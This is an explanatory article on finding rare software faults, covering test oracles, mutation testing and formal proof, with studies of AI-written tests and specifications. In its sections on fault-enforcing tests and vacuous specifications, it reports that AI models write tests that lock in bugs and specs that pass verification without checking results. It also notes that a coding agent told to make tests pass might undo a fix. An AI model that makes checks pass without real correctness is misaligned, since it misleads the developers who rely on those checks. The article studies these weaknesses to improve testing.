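Simulation reveals little about real speed or memory use. Datadog's agents had earlier written a replacement for Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. The replacement passed many kinds of tests, including simulation, but used eight times as much memory as Redis on real traffic. A simulator that runs one thread at a time would also have missed the lock contention behind the Microsoft 365 outage.

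### Comparing the methods

| Method | Faults it finds best | Setup | Computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | Crashes and hangs on odd inputs | Low, but higher for structured inputs | Hours or days on many processors |
| Property-based testing | Wrong results on odd inputs | A property and a generator for each feature | Usually seconds or minutes |
| Controlled scheduling | Races and deadlocks within one program | A special scheduler and tests with several threads | Thousands of runs, each two to three times slower |
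| Fault injection | Broken error handling | Low for one dependency, higher for a whole system | Real time, so a 30-second delay takes 30 seconds |
| Deterministic simulation | Combinations of faults and timing across machines | High, and much easier in a new system | Seconds per run, for up to millions of runs |

Generated inputs could have exposed the faults behind the 2025 outages at Google and Cloudflare, while simulation would have suited the timing fault behind the AWS outage that year.

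For an existing service, property-based tests and simple fault injection are probably the best place to start, because a team can add them to one feature or one dependency at a time. Language models make the properties cheap to write. In Naziri's study, writing the tests for one feature cost about $2.20. Simulation makes more sense for a new system that stores data on several machines, especially if agents will keep rewriting it, because the team can run every later change through the same simulator.

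## How can a test tell that a rare result is wrong, and can proof replace it?

A simulator can put a service through a million failovers, but the test still needs a way to tell whether the service behaved correctly each time. Testers call this the oracle problem. It is harder under rare conditions because requirements usually describe only ordinary use and don't specify the correct behavior for anything else.

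Suppose Ana has $100, Ben has nothing, and Ana pays Ben $30. Normally, Ana should end up with $70 and Ben with $30. But if the payment service's main database fails during the payment and a standby takes over, the payment may or may not have gone through before the switch. If the service hasn't confirmed the payment, it would also be acceptable for Ana to still have $100 and Ben nothing. With ten such payments in progress, there are up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 acceptable results, and a test that accepts only one of them will mostly raise false alarms.

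When a service is overloaded, refusing some requests may be the correct behavior. If it can handle 1,000 payments a second and 1,500 arrive, it should refuse about 500 and move no money for them. A test that counts every refusal as a failure would reject a well-designed service, but if the test allows any refusal, a service that refuses everything would pass. The tester also has to count completed payments and check that refused ones did not change any balances.

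### Ways to check a payment

Failover is easier to check if every payment has a number and the test client keeps retrying with the same number until it gets a confirmation. Each payment should then take effect exactly once, so there is only one correct set of final balances.

A reference program can calculate those balances. It might be a simple list of accounts in memory, with no databases to fail. Ron and colleagues used a reference program to judge their AI-written missile-defence programs, and checked the reference itself with 82 unit tests. For the payment service, the reference program must take its list of payments from the clients' confirmations. If it used the service's own records, a payment lost during failover would be missing from both calculations, and the balances would still match.

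A tester without a trusted reference can compare two separately written versions of a program. If their results disagree, at least one is wrong, but the tester doesn't know which. Agreement is weaker evidence, because versions often share failures, as Nogueira and colleagues found.

Metamorphic testing compares the results of related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer for either. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes an example for databases. For any condition, such as "the amount is over $5", each row either meets it, doesn't meet it, or lacks the value needed to decide. Three queries, one for each group, should together return exactly the rows in the table. After a failover, a tester could run these queries on the standby to look for damaged indexes. A tester could also check that the payment service produces the same balances from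 the same payments with and without a failover.

An invariant is a statement that should always be true, such as "payments between accounts don't change the total amount of money." Checking this takes little computation, even on a live service. Testers can also limit delay and memory, for example to five seconds per answer and 200 MB for waiting payments, and require a minimum number of completed payments.

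These checks find different faults:

| What goes wrong | Total unchanged | Same balances without failover | Reference program or second version | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana pays, but Ben gets nothing | Found | Found | Found | Missed |
| Ana pays Ben twice | Missed | Found | Found | Missed |
| The service confirms the payment, then loses it | Missed | Found | Found | Missed |
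| The money always goes to Carl | Missed | Missed | Found | Missed |
| The balances are right, but the answer takes 40 seconds | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
| The service charges a 2% fee because the team misread a contract that says 1% | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The third column of results assumes that the other program doesn't have the same fault. But in the last row, both programs have it, because the same team wrote them from the same misreading.

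An oracle can also be too strict. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives the example of a sorting test that requires items with equal keys to be in a particular order that nobody asked for. Similarly, a test that requires two simultaneous payments to appear in a fixed order on Ana's statement would reject correct code that lists them the other way round.

### AI-written tests that protect faults

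A model that reads faulty code may write a test that passes only while the fault remains, as in the earlier rounding example. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) call such tests fault-enforcing and measure how common they are.

They took 145 merged pull requests from three Python projects and made small changes to the code to create faults. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that some AI-written test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version. The researchers ran each test on both versions:

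| Project | Tests | Pass only on the faulty code | Pass only on the correct code | Pass on both | Fail on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciPy | 3,483 | 16.9% | 2.6% | 64.6% | 15.9% |
| Qiskit | 3,355 | 8.4% | 2.4% | 69.5% | 19.7% |
| pandas | 9,578 | 16.9% | 4.8% | 41.4% | 37.0% |

Tests that enforced the fault were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed it. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so a call with default settings raised an error, and the AI-written test expected that error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error of some kind. This is worrying for rare conditions because if a payment service wrongly rejects payments after a failover, a model could easily write a test that requires the rejection.

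These tests also last as a project changes. When Charoosaei and colleagues put the same faults into later versions of the projects, 83% to 91% of these tests still enforced their faults at the end of the period studied. A developer who repairs such a fault sees a failing test and may think the repair broke something. A coding agent told to make all tests pass might undo the repair.

The procedure accounts for part of this result. The model could revise each test up to six times to make it pass on the faulty code, as many test-writing tools do. Those tools usually discard tests that still fail, so they would have discarded every test that revealed a fault. Haiku 4.5 is also a small, fairly old model, and stronger models may do better.

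One remedy is to have models write tests without seeing the code. Konstantinou and colleagues found that models' tests caught more faults when the models worked from the task description alone. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eistv (2026) had models write test oracles from business requirements without seeing the program, and the oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program. This helps only if the requirements cover the rare condition, and few requirements mention failover.

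*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) points out that recording expected results from the code can also go wrong when the program was never meant to handle the input. A test might record the balances after a payment of −$30 and so require later versions to reproduce behavior nobody intended.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks whether a set of tests would detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The tests detect a mutant if at least one test fails when run on it.

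mutation score = mutants detected / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Equivalent mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test could detect them. In practice, people often have to estimate their number.

Suppose the payment service checks whether it has already processed a payment number, and a mutant lacks this check. Tests that never send the same payment twice will all pass on the mutant, so the team learns that these tests would miss a double charge.

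Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes a program that reads logical formulas. AI agents, mostly using Claude Opus 5.5, wrote both the program and its tests. The tests had all passed, giving no sign of a problem, but they detected only three of 18 mutants (about 17%), which are copies of the program with deliberate faults. Three of the undetected mutants could have led the system to accept a false claim, for example by confusing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". With 101 more tests, the suite detected all 18. The mutants targeted specific weaknesses, so 17% is not a typical score.

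A high mutation score shows that the tests detect changes to the current code, but that code may still be wrong. A fault-enforcing test can raise the score, because it fails when a mutant changes the faulty behaviour. Mutation also works poorly for missing code, because the tool has no line to change if, for example, the programmer forgot to set a time limit.

### What a proof establishes

Unlike a test, which checks one case, a proof can cover every case. The programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. A person or an AI system then writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a proof checker verifies each step. Tools such as Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, automate much of this.

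A simplified specification for moving money between accounts might look like this:

```
transfer(sender, receiver, amount)
  requires sender ≠ receiver
  requires 0 < amount ≤ balance[sender]
  ensures  total after = total before
```

The "requires" lines specify what the code may assume, and the "ensures" line specifies what must be true after it runs. If the code subtracts the amount from one balance and adds it to another, the total stays the same, because old total − amount + amount = old total. The proof therefore covers all amounts and accounts that meet the assumptions, including combinations a tester might not think of.

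But a program that does nothing also satisfies this specification, because the total stays the same. Adding "the receiver's balance rises by the amount" rules that out, but the program could still take the money from Carl instead of the sender. The specification must also state that the sender's balance falls by the amount and that no other balance changes.

Until recently, proof took too much work for most software. Donaldson cites seL4, a verified operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C code and about 165,000 lines of proof. Adding one feature to it took about a person-year of re-verification.

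### How well AI writes verified code

AI has rapidly reduced the effort of writing proofs, but models still write proofs much less reliably than code. *VeriContest* (May 2026) tests models on about 1,000 programming-contest problems in Rust. The best model wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems and correct specifications for 57.16%. Given both the code and the specification, it wrote a valid proof for only 13.82%. Given only the problem description, it produced all three for 6.76%.

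By October, writing proofs was no longer the obstacle. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) translated the programs and specifications into Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems for 1,007 problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also proved the 50 theorems that had taken Opus longest.

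The two results aren't directly comparable, because the May models had one attempt while Opus 5.5 could use the checker's feedback and submit up to 40 times. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran the benchmark's original type of proof task on the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. Opus 5.5 solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. It may have seen those published proofs in training, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before.

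In all these runs, Opus 5.5 received the code and an expert-reviewed specification. Serbanuta and colleagues, who also verify software for customers, leave open how well the results carry over to specifications written from scratch.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, show that when a model writes the specification as well as the program, the program can pass verification without its answer being checked. They had Claude Opus 4.7 follow another team's method for writing verified programs. On one set of simple tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no "ensures" line, which states what must be true of a program's result. Without that line, the verifier checked only properties such as whether the program terminates.

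Vempaty and colleagues' system requires a proof that each program meets a separate specification, which an AI agent also writes. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the proved programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, although faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also explain some failures. In one example they give, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires a result that isn't negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets it.

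Specifications prepared for benchmarks contain mistakes too. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports problems in 16 of 189 specifications in one benchmark and 18 of 161 in another. Property-based testing found most of them, and took nine minutes to find 13 of the 16. So a team that plans to prove its code correct should test the specification first.

### What stays outside the proof

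Several documented faults in verified software, or in the tools behind it, lay outside the proved code:

| Software | Fault | Location |
| --- | --- | --- |
| lean-zip, an AI-written compression program | A tiny archive can make the program write beyond the memory it reserved | Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses |
| lean-zip | An archive that claims to contain exabytes of data exhausts the memory | The archive reader, which had no proofs |
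| libcrux and hpke-rs, cryptographic libraries | Nine faults, one of which caused decryption failures in the Signal messaging app | Unverified code |
| libcrux | Four faults, including a wrong constant | Specifications and proof code |
| Lean, up to version 4.33.1 | Lean accepted a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Lean itself |

Ten agents built lean-zip and proved it correct without human help. One of its main theorems is that compressing data, up to a size limit, and then decompressing it returns the original. Lean (2026) also presents this theorem in a newer form. By itself, the theorem doesn't cover archives that the program didn't create, such as those an attacker has altered.

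*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test in which Claude attacked lean-zip with fuzzers. In over 105 million runs, Claude found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found the two faults in the table. A rare input triggers the runtime fault. When a program asks for memory, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size. If an archive gives its size as the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23, and the runtime reserves about 23 bytes for a vast amount of data. The fault was in runtime code that every Lean program relied on, not in lean-zip's own code, so a proof about lean-zip could not rule it out.

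*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) documents the 13 faults in the cryptographic libraries. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) gives a maintainer's view. In nine years of use, HACL*, another verified library, had two known specification errors, and faults appeared more often in the small unverified parts that adapt it to different machines. Bhargavan also describes a fault in a libcrux fallback routine that never ran on the modern Arm computers used for testing. Unverified fallback code is a typical place for a latent fault, and the proofs elsewhere in the library may have made people less likely to check it.

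The proof checker can be wrong too, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated for Lean in September. Lean's developers have since fixed that fault. For most teams, such faults are probably a smaller risk than a weak specification.

Even the step that reports a result can fall outside the proof. When Philipp deliberately swapped the commands for accepting and rejecting in an AI-written proof checker, the program still passed verification, but it printed "verified" whenever it rejected something. The original proof covered the decision but not the printed answer, and Philipp later extended it to cover both.

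Most specifications also omit time and memory. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) ran 127 verified programs on the original tests for easy and medium contest problems. Of these, 38 passed, 83 ran out of time and six ran out of memory. None gave a wrong answer. Translating the programs from Dafny to Python caused some of the slowness. A payment service could have a proof that it never loses money and still take an hour to respond during a failover.

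### Would cheap proofs have prevented the failures?

Donaldson is optimistic that AI can make proof practical for much larger software, because a checker rejects incorrect proofs, so an AI system's mistakes mostly waste time. Lean-zip supports this view, since its proved code survived an attack that found faults in the code around it. The sceptical view is that people forget rare conditions when they write the specification, so the proof will leave them out too. Donaldson also warns that a proof checker can't detect a mistake in the specification.

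The outages described earlier support both views. Google's new quota check crashed on a policy with blank fields. An attempt to prove that the code never uses a missing value, whatever the policy contains, would have failed and exposed the fault, even if nobody had thought of blank fields. An attempt to prove that Cloudflare's module never crashes would likewise have exposed the problem with its limit of 200 features, although someone would still have had to decide what the module should do with a longer list. For the leaking connection pool, it would be enough to require that all 50 connections are back in the pool whenever no request is in progress.

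The AWS fault is harder to catch with a proof. One process checked that its plan was newer, then paused before writing it. A proof would expose this only if the model of the system allowed other processes to act during the pause. If the model treated the check and the write as a single step, the proof would succeed despite the fault. The Microsoft outage depended on how long tasks waited for a lock under load, which most proofs don't cover.

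Proof is therefore most useful against unexpected inputs, because a general rule such as "never crash" covers inputs that nobody listed. It's much less useful when the specification leaves out part of the environment. Suppose a team proves that every confirmed payment takes effect exactly once, assuming that the standby database has a copy of every confirmed payment. If the standby is one second behind and the service handles 1,000 payments a second, a failover could lose 1,000 confirmed payments. The proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't cover this failover because its assumption would be false.

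A team can reduce this risk by testing the assumptions. Philipp required the agents to list every assumption in their proofs. For the payment service, the list would include the assumption that the standby has a copy of every confirmed payment. The team could test this by cutting off the main database immediately after a payment is confirmed and checking whether the standby has it.
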